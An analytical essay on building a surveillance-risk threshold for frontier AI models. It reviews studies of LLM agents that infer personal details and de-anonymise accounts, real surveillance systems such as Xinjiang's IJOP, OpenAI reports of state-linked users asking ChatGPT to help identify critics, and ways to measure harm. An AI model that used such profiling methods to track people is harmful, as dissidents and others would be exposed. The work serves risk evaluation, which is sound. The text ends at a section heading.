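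Du, Li and colleagues (2025) automated more of the work in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. Their system, AutoProfiler, uses four cooperating AI agents to collect an account's posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions, without a fixed list of things to look for. On 250 Reddit accounts, it found an average of 86 details per person. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 details and judged every one with a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5 from the system to be correct. But they had no independent record of who these users were, so they could check only whether the details followed from the posts, not whether they were true.

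For that reason, the researchers also tested AutoProfiler on 220 Twitter accounts whose owners were known, after masking names and places in the tweets. Depending on the model, 82% to 91% of the inferred details were right. The researchers checked details about academics against public web pages. For celebrities and other verified figures, they used GPT-4 to judge whether each detail was consistent with the information it had about the person, so GPT-4 was grading other models' output and sometimes its own. A profile cost $0.59 and took about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a human.

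AutoProfiler's design mattered more than the choice between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Du and colleagues used only the agent that extracts details, running on GPT-4, the profiles pointed to the right public figure 72% of the time. With all four agents, this rose to 92%. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 in the full system added only three percentage points, and some of the test data may have been in GPT-5's training data. A developer that tested the model alone could badly underestimate what a user with some engineering skill could do with it.

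GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and models have improved a great deal since, so its accuracy in both studies is probably lower than a current model would achieve on the same posts. But a current model might not exceed GPT-4's reported accuracy across a population, because most people write less and reveal less in their writing than the people in these samples. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their Reddit users were unusually active.

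### How much research concerns surveillance

Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading machine learning, language and security conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% covered training-data leakage and 43.6% covered the exposure of data that users give to a provider, including much work on encryption and decentralised training. Only 5.8% covered attribute inference, 2.0% leaks through AI agents and similar systems, and 0.2% the gathering of scattered public facts about a person. Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have concentrated on problems that suit established techniques, such as differential privacy, rather than on the most pressing harms.

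The count supports the claim about attention better than the claim about harm, because the number of papers on a threat doesn't measure how many people it hurts. Most of the ten-year period also came before language models could profile people from raw text. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers and was right on 96% of a sample of 50. That is accurate enough for the large categories, but 0.2% of 1,322 is about three papers, so a few mistakes could double that share or reduce it to zero.

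Inference, aggregation and agent leaks together made up 4.4% of the privacy papers at machine learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language conferences. Language and security conferences are therefore better places to start looking for results to use in a surveillance threshold, though researchers can expect to discard most of what they find there.

### A screening procedure

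The following steps sort results into those to keep, those to keep with a correction, and those to set aside.

1. Write down what the attacker has at the start and what the model adds. If the test measures only whether the model agrees to help, as in Hussain's work on ChatGPT, treat the result as evidence about safeguards and set it aside.
2. Apply the deletion test. If the attack would fail without the target's data in the training set, set the result aside, unless the person using the model put the data there.
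3. Check whether the attacker can choose the target. Set the result aside if the attack exposes only whoever happens to be vulnerable.
4. Find out how the researchers knew that an answer was right. A confirmed identity is strong evidence, while a human label or another model's opinion calls for a correction.
5. Compare the test with the intended scenario, including who was in the sample, how much they had written and which model the researchers used. Keep the result as it stands if the differences are unimportant, and otherwise state the correction it needs.

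Results that fail the screening may still matter a great deal for data protection. They just shouldn't enter a surveillance estimate.

| Result | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 604 memorised passages among 1,800 candidates from GPT-2 (Carlini and colleagues) | Set aside | The attack had no chosen target and depended on the training set |
| Gigabytes of training data from open and closed models (Nasr and colleagues) | Set aside | It depends on the training set, and an amount of text is not a number of people |
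| 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members found at a 0.1% false positive rate (Carlini and colleagues) | Set aside | The attacker already has the record |
| 85.5% accuracy on personal characteristics (Staab and colleagues) | Keep with correction | It covers only what human readers could label, in forums chosen for personal content |
| 82% to 91% of details correct on Twitter (Du and colleagues) | Keep with correction | The sample was public figures and academics, and GPT-4 judged some of the answers |
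| 92% of public figures named from their profiles (Du and colleagues) | Set aside for ordinary people | The test let GPT-4 use what it remembered about famous people |
| About 100,000 tokens (short units of text) processed per Twitter profile (Du and colleagues) | Keep | The researchers measured it directly, and anyone can apply current prices |
| 67% of accounts identified at 90% precision (Lermen and colleagues) | Keep with correction | Precision will change with the size of the population and the rarity of the targets |

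Only one result here, a measure of computing work, needs no correction, because it does not depend on whether the profiles were accurate. However, it would change for accounts with many more posts than the Twitter users' average of about 123.

### A public figure's address

If a model with no web access correctly states where a well-known politician lives, the address must have come from its training data, so the result fails the deletion test and doesn't count. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) acknowledges that the line between memorised personal information and knowledge of common facts is blurred. A surveillance threshold can be set without drawing that line, because a web search would usually turn up the same address and the model's copy becomes useless when the politician moves.

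The exception is information that has since disappeared from the web. GPT-2 had memorised some pages that their owners later took down, so a model can expose a person's address even after they have removed it. This is a real harm, but it is limited to information in the training set.

Privacy results are more relevant when the model can search. An agent that finds a local councillor's current address by combining several public documents is doing surveillance, and will probably get better at it as models improve. An evaluator can distinguish this from leakage by running the test with and without web access, preferably on people who are not famous. Correct answers without access suggest leakage, so the relevant results are the extra correct answers with access.

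### A model fine-tuned on police files

If a police force fine-tunes a model on its case files, the information ends up in the model's weights, as it does in ordinary leakage. But the police put it there and could already read it. An officer who asks the model who attended a banned meeting is using it to search the files, so its answers belong in a surveillance estimate, which is why step 2 makes an exception. The right comparison is with an ordinary model that can look things up in the same files, because the fine-tuning may add nothing.

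An outsider who gains access to the model poses a separate risk. Mireshghallah and Li, citing Ramakrishnan and Balaji, report that fine-tuning typically raises memorisation from 0–5% to 60–75%. Membership inference is also more serious here, because revealing that someone has a police file can do harm by itself. The force should test for both, but these tests measure leakage, not how well the model finds dissidents.

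A model can also mix up the files stored in its weights. Carlini and colleagues saw GPT-2 describe a real murder and attribute it to a person killed in an unrelated nightclub shooting. If a police model merged two files like this, it could direct officers to an innocent person. An evaluation should therefore count false accusations as well as correct answers.

### Recall that helps identification

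In many realistic tests, the model uses both inference and memorised training data. An agent trying to name the owner of an anonymous account might work out her profession from her posts and then identify her from something in its training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training sets include Reddit and Hacker News, the forum their 338 accounts came from. They found that more reasoning effort substantially improved the results, which suggests that memorisation is not the whole explanation. They also argue that memorisation would not reduce the threat on platforms that are in the training data.

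A secret police force would not care how the model arrived at a name, so an evaluator should count the identification as a success whether or not memorized training data helped. But the result is harder to apply to people the model has never read about. In a hypothetical example, an attack identifies 60% of people whose posts predate the end of the model's training data, and 40% of people whose posts are all newer. If three-quarters of a target group have only newer posts, the expected rate is 45%, whereas a test on old posts alone would have suggested 60%.

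Researchers can measure this by adding a second test set made up of posts written after the training data ends. The people in both sets should have written a similar amount. Otherwise, a lower score on the newer posts might only mean that the model had less text to use.

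## Specifying who is watched, by whom and with what data

Before an evaluator can compare a privacy test with a surveillance scenario, someone has to write the scenario down. "The model could help a government track dissidents" is too vague, because it covers both a clerk who looks up one blogger and a ministry that follows an entire opposition. A more useful statement has eight blanks:

> Actor A, with data D, can track fraction f of group T in population N, at precision p, within time t, and at cost c per tracked person.

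The developer fills in the blanks before testing the model. T is the target group, the people the actor wants to find and follow, and f is the coverage, the share of that group the actor tracks. A member of the group counts as tracked if the actor has correctly identified them and keeps their record current for a stated period, so linking an account to a name is not enough.

### The stages of an operation

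An operation that tracks people has five stages.

- Collecting: the actor gathers material about the population, such as posts, register entries or camera images.
- Screening: it picks out people who may belong to the target group.
- Identifying: it links an account, face or phone to a named person.
- Keeping current: it updates the record as people move house, change accounts or go quiet.
- Acting: it uses the record, for instance to question someone or have them dismissed.

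The order can vary. A police force that starts from identity cards already knows everyone's name and only has to screen, while one that starts from anonymous posts usually screens first and identifies people later. Acting comes after a person already counts as tracked, but it belongs in the scenario because it largely determines how severe the harm is.

Privacy tests cover these stages unevenly. The Reddit profiling by Staab and colleagues is evidence about screening, and the account matching by Lermen and colleagues is evidence about identifying. Neither experiment measured how well a model keeps a record up to date over months.

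### What AI contributed in documented cases

The most detailed public evidence about a whole surveillance operation concerns the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang, China. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a security company reverse-engineered the phone app that officials use with the system. Officials use the app to enter personal details, report anything suspicious, and receive orders to investigate people the system has flagged. The system also draws on cameras, checkpoints, electricity use and the locations of phones, identity cards and vehicles. It appears to cover everyone in the region.

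AI helped mainly with collecting data and identifying people, for example by using face recognition to match a person to their identity card photo. The screening seems to have been much cruder. Human Rights Watch found that much of it followed simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to somebody else. Much of the work was also manual. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit residents regularly, and the officials entered what they learned into apps. The workings of the central system are still largely unknown, including whether it did more sophisticated analysis. The app dates from November 2017, before language models could have done any of this.

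Evidence about language models is much thinner, and most of it comes from accounts that OpenAI has banned. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes operators, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. They claimed that the tool looked for calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and that they had passed its findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. One account also used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code, which mostly named a small version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, as the model doing the analysis. Any screening therefore ran on a model other than ChatGPT. OpenAI could not verify the claims or establish whether anyone had deployed the tool.

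Some users have directly asked ChatGPT to help identify people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user who asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another who asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answers. These cases are weak evidence about capability, since the model may have declined to look further or the answers may not have been online.

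Two reports from 2026 suggest a larger effort but leave the same gap. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to the status reports, the operations employed hundreds of people and ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen locally. OpenAI matched some of the claims to public traces, including a website that published personal information about dissidents. The user also described the arrest of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but it is unclear whether AI helped find her.

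The second report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes a request for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing data and nothing on how to collect it. OpenAI could not determine which institution the users worked for.

These cases are good evidence that some people working for or selling to a state want AI for surveillance, but none of them includes figures for coverage, precision or cost, so they are poor evidence of what the AI achieves. OpenAI also sees only its own service, and the more serious work may be happening on models that run elsewhere.

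More information about deployed systems would help, but little is public. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including the IJOP, face recognition in the Moscow metro and number-plate cameras in the United States. They found limited information about evaluations of these systems, except for British police vans with face recognition and a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam. They also argued that AI can enable authoritarian practices without being highly capable, and the IJOP's simple rules support this claim. If they are right, a threshold based on what a frontier model adds will miss much of the surveillance that already exists.

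### Actor, data and population

The developer should choose the actor and its data together, because the same model can be nearly useless to one actor and very useful to another. Xinjiang's police link their records to national identity numbers, so they seldom need a model to identify someone. A foreign intelligence service that watches exiles has no population register for them and may need a model to identify them. If both actors matter, an average of the two would describe neither, so the developer should write a threshold sentence for each.

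The data specified should include any that the actor could plausibly add during the period. Moscow introduced Sfera, a system in its metro, as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022, according to Sania and colleagues, police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. An evaluator who had listed only the data that Moscow's police held before Sfera would not have accounted for these identifications.

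The population should contain everyone the actor is searching for, including people who left no usable data and so can't be covered by a test. If a fifth of the target group never posts online, the actor misses that fifth, so the reported coverage should be no higher than 80%.

### Currency and the period

A definition of "track" needs to specify what a current record contains and how old it may be. A correct name with last year's address may be enough for a travel ban but useless for an arrest. More frequent updates make the operation more expensive, so a developer can't specify its cost without specifying the update interval.

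The sentence should also state both the deadline for reaching the required coverage and how long each record has to stay current. Otherwise, an actor could meet the deadline by identifying half the group within a year, even if it had lost track of most of them by the end of that year.

### Tolerance for error

A police state may accept low precision, which researchers usually treat as a sign that an attack doesn't work. According to Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), a leaked official document, the IJOP gave authorities in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

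That is 67% of the people on the list. The figure measures how often officials detained the people they were told to check, not how often the list was right about them (its precision). Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) instructed officials to put anyone they could not clear of suspicion in "concentrated training" and investigate further. Under a rule like that, many false positives are detained and so look like successes.

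An official in the region gave a similar account in an interview for Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), saying that after local areas received arrest quotas, officials began to arrest people at random, including drunkards and "people who are lazy". Tolerance for error can be high even when the consequences are lethal. Sania and colleagues cite reports that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza, had a 10% error margin, and that analysts spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male.

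A threshold that required 95% precision could therefore miss operations that a government would be willing to run. However, a regime that only wants to fill a quota doesn't need AI, because it doesn't matter whom it picks. The threshold sentence is meant for actors who want particular people. For them, a sensible minimum is the lowest precision at which they would still have the resources to check the results and find those people. The evaluator should also report the number of people the operation would wrongly flag, not only the percentage.

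### Defining the target group

The target group is the hardest part to specify, because "dissident" has no observable definition. The regime decides who counts as one and can change its mind. Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. The reasons listed for their detention included studying the Quran without permission, using a file-sharing app, repeatedly switching off a phone and being "born after the 1980s". Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detainees, and most of those were detained because of a relative.

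One woman on the list, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, came to the police's attention because she had received four calls from a foreign number that belonged to her sister. The system seems to have identified both the woman and the calls correctly. But she was a "correct" result only in the sense that the authorities decided to treat her as one.

It helps to separate identity errors from membership errors. An identity error links an account or phone to the wrong person, and researchers can check for it if they know who the owner is. A membership error places someone in the target group who doesn't belong there, and checking for it requires a definition of the group. Evaluators have to use a proxy for membership, and none is ideal.

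| Proxy for "dissident" | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a named party or union | A membership list gives a clear right answer | It leaves out informal supporters, and an actor with the list may not need the model |
| A specific act, such as organising a protest | Researchers can date it and check that it happened | It leaves out people the regime fears for other reasons |
| Opinions given in a confidential survey | It includes critics who have never acted | People who live under repression may lie |
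| Names on leaked detention lists | It shows whom a real regime pursued | It includes random arrests, and using the names could endanger people |
| Human judgements of which posts a regime would dislike | It is cheap and resembles a censor's work | It measures agreement with the labellers, who may be wrong about the regime |

The best way to define a threshold's targets is probably by a specific act. Researchers could recruit volunteers who have organised lawful protests in a free country and also write under a pseudonym, then test whether a model can find them among other people. The volunteers would probably take less care to hide than people in a police state, so researchers would need to correct the result for this. This group is also narrower than the one a regime like Xinjiang's would pursue, but it is more useful than a broader group whose membership researchers can't check.

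### The running example

The calculations that follow use an invented country. Every number in this table is an assumption, chosen to be easy to work with.

| Blank | Value in the invented country |
|---|---|
| Actor (A) | The national security service |
| Data (D) | Public online text and the population register, but no intercepted messages or phone locations |
| Population (N) | 50 million adults, of whom 80% have usable online text |
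| Target group (T) | 50,000 adults who organised or promoted an anti-government protest in the past year, openly or under a pseudonym |
| Fraction (f) | Half the target group |
| Precision (p) | Left open for now |
| Time (t) | One year |
| Cost (c) | No more than $500 per tracked person |

A record counts as current if the service has the person's correct name, address and active accounts, and rechecks them every month from identification until the end of the year. The proposed threshold is 25,000 tracked people at a total cost of at most $12.5 million. Only correctly identified people count toward the 25,000, but the budget must also cover work spent on people the service flags by mistake.

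The target group is 0.1% of adults. Precision is left unspecified because it depends heavily on this base rate, but it greatly affects how many people are wrongly flagged. Finding 25,000 members would mean wrongly flagging about 2,800 other people at 90% precision and 225,000 at 10%.

If the 80% figure applies to the target group, 40,000 of its 50,000 members have text the model can use. To track 25,000 people from their text, the service would have to succeed with 62.5% of those 40,000, after losses at every stage. Applying the 80% figure to this group is a guess, because people who promote protests may post more than average or may have learned to post less. If only 60% of the group had usable text, the service would need to succeed with 83% of them. If less than 50% had it, the service could not reach the threshold from text.

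## Stating the severity of surveillance without counting deaths

A threshold of 25,000 tracked people describes the size of an operation, but not the harm it does. Frontier frameworks mostly state harm in deaths or dollars, and neither fits surveillance well. Some of the people a government tracks may die, but many more will lose their freedom or their job, or stop saying what they think. A developer that wants to compare the harm from surveillance with that from a pandemic or a cyberattack needs another measure, and five are plausible.

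| Measure | Unit | Data needed | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost liberty | Person-years in detention | Number of detainees and length of detention | It ignores everyone who stays out of prison |
| Opposition disabled | Share of the target group that can no longer organise | Activity of the same people before and after | People also stop for other reasons, or carry on in secret |
| Persistence and reversibility | Years until the effect fades | Surveys or records covering decades | Nobody can observe it in time to decide on a release |
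| Money | Lost income | Earnings with and without the surveillance | The same repression looks milder in a poor country |
| Legal classification | Whether the conduct is an international crime | Evidence of policy, intent and scale | The answer is a yes or no, and usually comes years later |

### Converting imprisonment into years

Person-years are the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose the security service in the invented country tracks 25,000 members of the target group and imprisons one in five of them for five years. That makes 5,000 prisoners and 25,000 person-years of lost liberty. For comparison, 1,000 deaths, each 40 years early, come to 40,000 person-years of lost life.

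Taken at face value, the imprisonment is as bad as 625 deaths. But this assumes that a year in prison is as bad as a year lost to death, and most people would probably prefer a year in an ordinary prison to losing the year altogether. The comparison therefore depends on a weight:

| Badness of a prison year relative to a year lost to death | Weighted person-years | Equivalent number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
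| 0.2 | 5,000 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 12,500 | about 313 |
| 1 | 25,000 | 625 |
| 1.6 | 40,000 | 1,000 |

For the imprisonment to match 1,000 deaths, a year in prison would have to be 1.6 times as bad as a year lost to death. That might be true of a camp where guards torture the inmates, but would be hard to defend for an ordinary prison. Health researchers publish survey-based weights for many diseases, but imprisonment does not seem to have a standard weight. A developer should therefore report the unweighted total and its chosen weight separately, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own.

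The length of detention matters just as much. At a weight of 0.5, the same 5,000 prisoners would have to serve 16 years each to reach 40,000. Shorter detentions can also produce a large total if enough people are held. The 15,683 people whom the Xinjiang authorities sent to "education and training" after a single week's list in June 2017 would account for 25,000 person-years if they stayed for about 19 months on average.

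Person-years should also include people the service imprisons by mistake. If it imprisoned wrongly flagged people at the same rate and for the same length of time as its targets, they would add about 2,800 person-years at 90% precision and 225,000 at 10%, nine times the total for the targets. By this measure, a less accurate model can do more harm than a more accurate one if the regime acts on its answers. The evaluator should therefore give separate totals for the two groups.

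The 25,000 figure leaves out the 20,000 people whom the service tracks but does not imprison, some of whom may lose their jobs or leave the country. It also leaves out everyone who is never tracked but becomes more careful. If each of the 50 million adults lost the equivalent of 53 minutes a year, a ten-thousandth of their time, by avoiding certain topics and people, the loss over five years would be another 25,000 person-years, as much as the target group loses to imprisonment.

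No one can measure a loss that small, so if it were added to the total, a guess would determine the result. Many people would also deny that any number of lost hours could equal 5,000 people spending five years in a cell. It is better to report the wider effects separately, in units that suit them.

### The share of an opposition that stops

Person-years do not depend on who is in prison. If the service locked up 5,000 random motorists for five years, the total would be the same, but the opposition would be unharmed. The share of the opposition that the operation disables captures this difference. In the example, the 5,000 prisoners are 10% of the target group. If half of the other 20,000 tracked people also gave up politics, the share would rise to 30%.

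This measure is closer to what a surveilling government wants, but the data are difficult to collect. Researchers would have to follow the same activists before and after the operation, and would struggle to tell those who went underground from those who gave up. The share also counts all members equally, but losing the 500 people who run the organisations might do more damage than losing 5,000 who share their posts. It should be reported with a headcount, because 30% of a movement of 50 is only 15 people.

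### Lasting effects in East Germany

The best evidence on persistence comes from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, ordinary citizens who reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimated how this surveillance affected people after the regime had gone.

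The Stasi may have recruited more informers where it expected trouble, so simply comparing places with many and few informers would be misleading. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. East Germany's central authorities decided nearly everything, but the Stasi's district offices chose their own surveillance strategies, so these counties could have quite different numbers of informers for reasons unrelated to the counties themselves. The researchers predicted each county's density of informers from the average density in the rest of its district. They then followed people who had lived in these counties before the Wall fell, wherever they moved afterwards.

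They report that an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers (about 1.4 more per thousand residents, compared with an average of 3.8) lowered trust in strangers by about 0.1 standard deviations and the share of people who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points. The same increase reduced monthly income by €84, roughly the effect of 0.6 fewer years of schooling, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

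Political interest and engagement were already lower just after reunification in 1990, and the economic losses appeared by the mid-1990s. Some effects had weakened by the late 2000s, but the economic ones were still statistically significant. They were smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime. This suggests the harm lasts at least two decades but fades between generations.

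The border comparison is good evidence that informers reduced trust. Informer density did not predict differences between paired counties in the 1920s and 1930s, and controlling for political arrests barely changed the results. Pairing the counties mattered, because across all counties, more informers went with slightly higher trust. But the study compares more surveillance with less in a country where everyone knew about the Stasi, so it can't measure the total effect of living under surveillance. It also provides little evidence about surveillance by machines, because part of the damage to trust probably came from learning that a friend might be an informer, which doesn't happen when a model reads public posts.

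The finding on trust is also in dispute. D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022), in *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, used the same household survey and compared places along district borders, but found no relationship between informer density and trust. They found lasting conformity instead. People from heavily watched counties were more likely to report mainstream political views and less likely to attend church or say they were gay, though they were no less likely to be religious. A one-standard-deviation increase in informers reduced the chance that a household had a loan other than a mortgage by 3.2 percentage points, or 11%, which D'Acunto and colleagues interpret as deference to a German norm of frugality.

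The two teams studied somewhat different people, which may explain part of the disagreement. D'Acunto and colleagues looked only at heads of household and included the children of the original respondents. Both teams found effects decades later, so the evidence that the effects persist is stronger than the evidence for any particular mechanism.

Nothing justifies applying the income result of €84 a month to another country, because it measures what former subjects of one dictatorship earned in a market economy after that dictatorship had ended. Applying it to the invented country's 30 million workers would give a misleading loss from surveillance of about €30 billion a year, or €300 billion over ten years, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe economic harm. Even a correct estimate would value a political prisoner mainly by lost wages, so it's better to use money only as a check on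 the other measures.

### Reading habits after the Snowden disclosures

Surveillance can change the behaviour of people who are never arrested or even singled out. Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency gave researchers a date when many people learned they might be watched. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined what happened to Wikipedia traffic after the disclosures.

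"Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use" tracked monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords on a US government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb". Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013 than before. A regression that allowed for existing trends and for Wikipedia's total traffic estimated an immediate drop of almost 30%, or about 850,000 views a month.

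The timing fits a chilling effect, where people avoid something lawful because they fear being watched. But Penney had no real control group, because news of the disclosures reached readers everywhere at once. Interest in terrorism could have fallen around the same time for another reason. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have temporarily raised it just before the disclosures.

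It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. Penney claims in the abstract that the long-term trend changed too, but his first set of results showed no significant change in trend. Two months with extreme readings make the trend harder to judge. During the Gaza conflict of July 2014, the article on Hamas alone received 1.2 million views, about nine times its monthly average. A spike so near the end of the data could hide a decline in views of the other articles.

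The larger problem for a severity estimate is that page views don't measure how many people were affected, and a person who avoids an article about dirty bombs hasn't necessarily lost much. The study is more useful as a warning about secrecy. Readers could react only because they had heard about the programme. A covert operation might produce no chilling effect while it gathered names for later arrests, and an evaluator who used self-censorship as the main measure would conclude that it was harmless.

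### Arrests and unrest in China

The Chinese evidence is closer to the scenario in a threshold, because it concerns digital tools and an authoritarian government that is still in power. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that dictators do not know who really opposes them. Without this information, a ruler may try to keep everyone content by spending on services. Digital surveillance identifies the radicals, so the ruler can repress them and spend less on everyone else.

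Xu tested this by comparing changes over time in Chinese counties that installed digital surveillance with changes in counties that had not yet installed it. He found that surveillance led to more arrests of political activists and less provision of public goods. The reduction in public goods matters for severity because it suggests that surveillance also harms people who never oppose the government. The first three measures in the table don't include this kind of harm, such as when a county doesn't build a clinic because it no longer needs to win residents' loyalty.

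Comparing changes removes the effect of fixed differences between counties, such as wealth or a history of protest. But officials may have installed the systems where they expected opposition to grow. In that case arrests might have risen anyway, and the estimate would be too high. The comparison also treats the surveillance system as a whole, so it can't show how much AI contributed.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies facial recognition by combining records of purchases by local governments in China with data on local unrest. It finds that unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. To separate the second effect from the first, the study used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but has no obvious connection with a government's earlier purchases. Weather that would normally bring more people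 onto the streets produced less unrest where the government had bought more of the technology.

This is better evidence that facial recognition suppresses protest than a before-and-after comparison would be. But a government that buys cameras may also change its policing in other ways, and we can't use the weather to separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the cameras. Less unrest also doesn't necessarily mean that an opposition is disabled, since people can still meet indoors.

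### Whether surveillance can make a regime permanent

If AI surveillance is as bad as the catastrophes that frameworks already cover, the main reason is probably political. The argument has three premises:

1. Cheap tracking prevents organised opposition.
2. Without organised opposition, rulers are hard to remove.
3. If rulers are hard to remove, the harm is hard to reverse.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued a version of the first premise in a January 2026 essay. According to Euronews' *Humanity needs to wake up to AI threats, Anthropic CEO says* (2026), he wrote that a powerful AI could search billions of conversations for signs of disloyalty and help a government suppress it before it spread. Euronews also reports his fear that autocrats could "permanently steal" their citizens' freedom, but in its account this refers to AI that gives rulers strategic advice, not to surveillance.

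The Chinese studies support the first premise, and so does some theory. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) uses a game-theoretic model of preventive repression to argue that new technology may strengthen authoritarian control, even though it also helps opponents organise. The model shows that this outcome is possible but not how common it is. Governments also combine methods, which makes the effect of tracking hard to isolate. Feldstein's *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* describes leaders who use targeted surveillance with internet blocking and disinformation to prevent mass demonstrations.

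East Germany is the obvious counterexample. It had one of the densest surveillance networks in history, but opposition grew throughout the 1980s and the Wall fell in November 1989. The Stasi knew a great deal about the leading dissidents, but once hundreds of thousands of people were on the streets, that knowledge was of little use to a government unwilling to shoot protesters. The Stasi relied on paper files and slow human reports, and a model might plausibly detect a movement while it was still small enough to stop. Even so, it is safer to limit the first premise to the claim that cheap tracking makes opposition harder to organise, rather than that it prevents opposition.

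The second premise is weaker because popular movements are only one threat to a ruler. Coups, lost wars and economic collapse also remove governments, and East Germany's leaders fell partly because the Soviet Union stopped supporting them. A ruler can use the same surveillance on generals and ministers, which may make a coup less likely. But whoever runs the surveillance system then knows everyone's secrets and becomes a possible rival. Dictatorships that rely more on digital repression tend to last longer, but this may be because stable dictatorships can afford more of it.

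The third premise combines how long the regime lasts with how long the harm lasts. A lasting regime can keep imprisoning people, so the person-years keep accumulating. The East German evidence shows that some harm also continues after the regime has gone, which makes surveillance severe even if the second premise is false. But the same evidence suggests that the harm is not permanent, since East Germans have been able to read their Stasi files since 1992 and the measured effects are smaller in the younger generation. "Hard to reverse" may therefore mean a few decades in many cases. That is still a very large harm, but it differs from a future in which no later generation could recover.

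Someone who gave each premise a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about 22%. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show that a person can doubt every step and still take the conclusion seriously. A developer whose framework covers unlikely catastrophes has no reason to require near-certainty here, but would still have to ask how much its own model adds to the danger.

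### Classification as a crime against humanity

A developer could avoid choosing a number by asking whether the operation would be an international crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, defines crimes against humanity as certain acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Repeatedly committing those acts under a state policy can count as such an attack, even without military action.

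Two of those acts, imprisonment and persecution, are especially relevant. Imprisonment counts if it violates fundamental rules of international law. Persecution means intentionally and severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of the group they belong to, such as a political group. It counts only in connection with another listed act or another crime within the court's jurisdiction.

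In the invented country, a policy of imprisoning 5,000 people for lawful protest could well qualify on both grounds. The tracking would help show that the state selected its victims for their politics. If the service only tracked people and never detained or otherwise attacked them, the case would be much weaker, because surveillance is not itself a listed act and a prosecutor would struggle to connect it to one.

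A proposal in Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* would close this gap. The essay appeared on 26 January 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). In Euronews' paraphrase, Amodei argues that large-scale use of AI for surveillance "should be considered" a crime against humanity. He is proposing what the law should be, not claiming that such surveillance is already a crime. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he lists AI mass surveillance among four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, alongside autonomous weapons, personalised propaganda and strategic advice.

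The proposal would let a court act before the arrests begin, when intervention would help most. But "large-scale" needs a definition. Many democracies also collect communications in bulk, and a rule that covered all of them would have little chance of adoption. A narrower version might require that the state select people for their politics or religion, but that would be close to the crime of persecution with the required connection to another crime removed.

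The main advantage of a legal test is that, unlike a threshold that covers only "unlawful" surveillance, it does not depend on what a government permits at home.

Its main weakness is timing. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity, five years after the weekly lists of 2017. Neither China nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court, so a verdict may never come. A developer deciding whether to release a model would have to predict how a court would judge conduct that has not happened.

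A legal category is also a poor guide to size, because an operation against 500 people and one against 500,000 could both qualify. It is more useful as a filter, so the developer could first check whether the scenario involves the kind of conduct the Rome Statute describes, then judge its severity by person-years and the share of the opposition disabled. The filter would exclude a police force that finds and imprisons 5,000 violent criminals after fair trials, even though its person-years might equal those of an operation that qualifies.

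## Correcting attack results for population size and rare targets

Researchers usually test a privacy attack on a few hundred or thousand people, with a right answer always there to find. A security service would run the same attack on millions of people, most of whom don't interest it. In a larger population, more people resemble the right one, so the attack finds a smaller share of its targets. When targets are rare, a larger share of its answers are also wrong, even if it is as accurate on each person as before.

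### What the 338-account test measured

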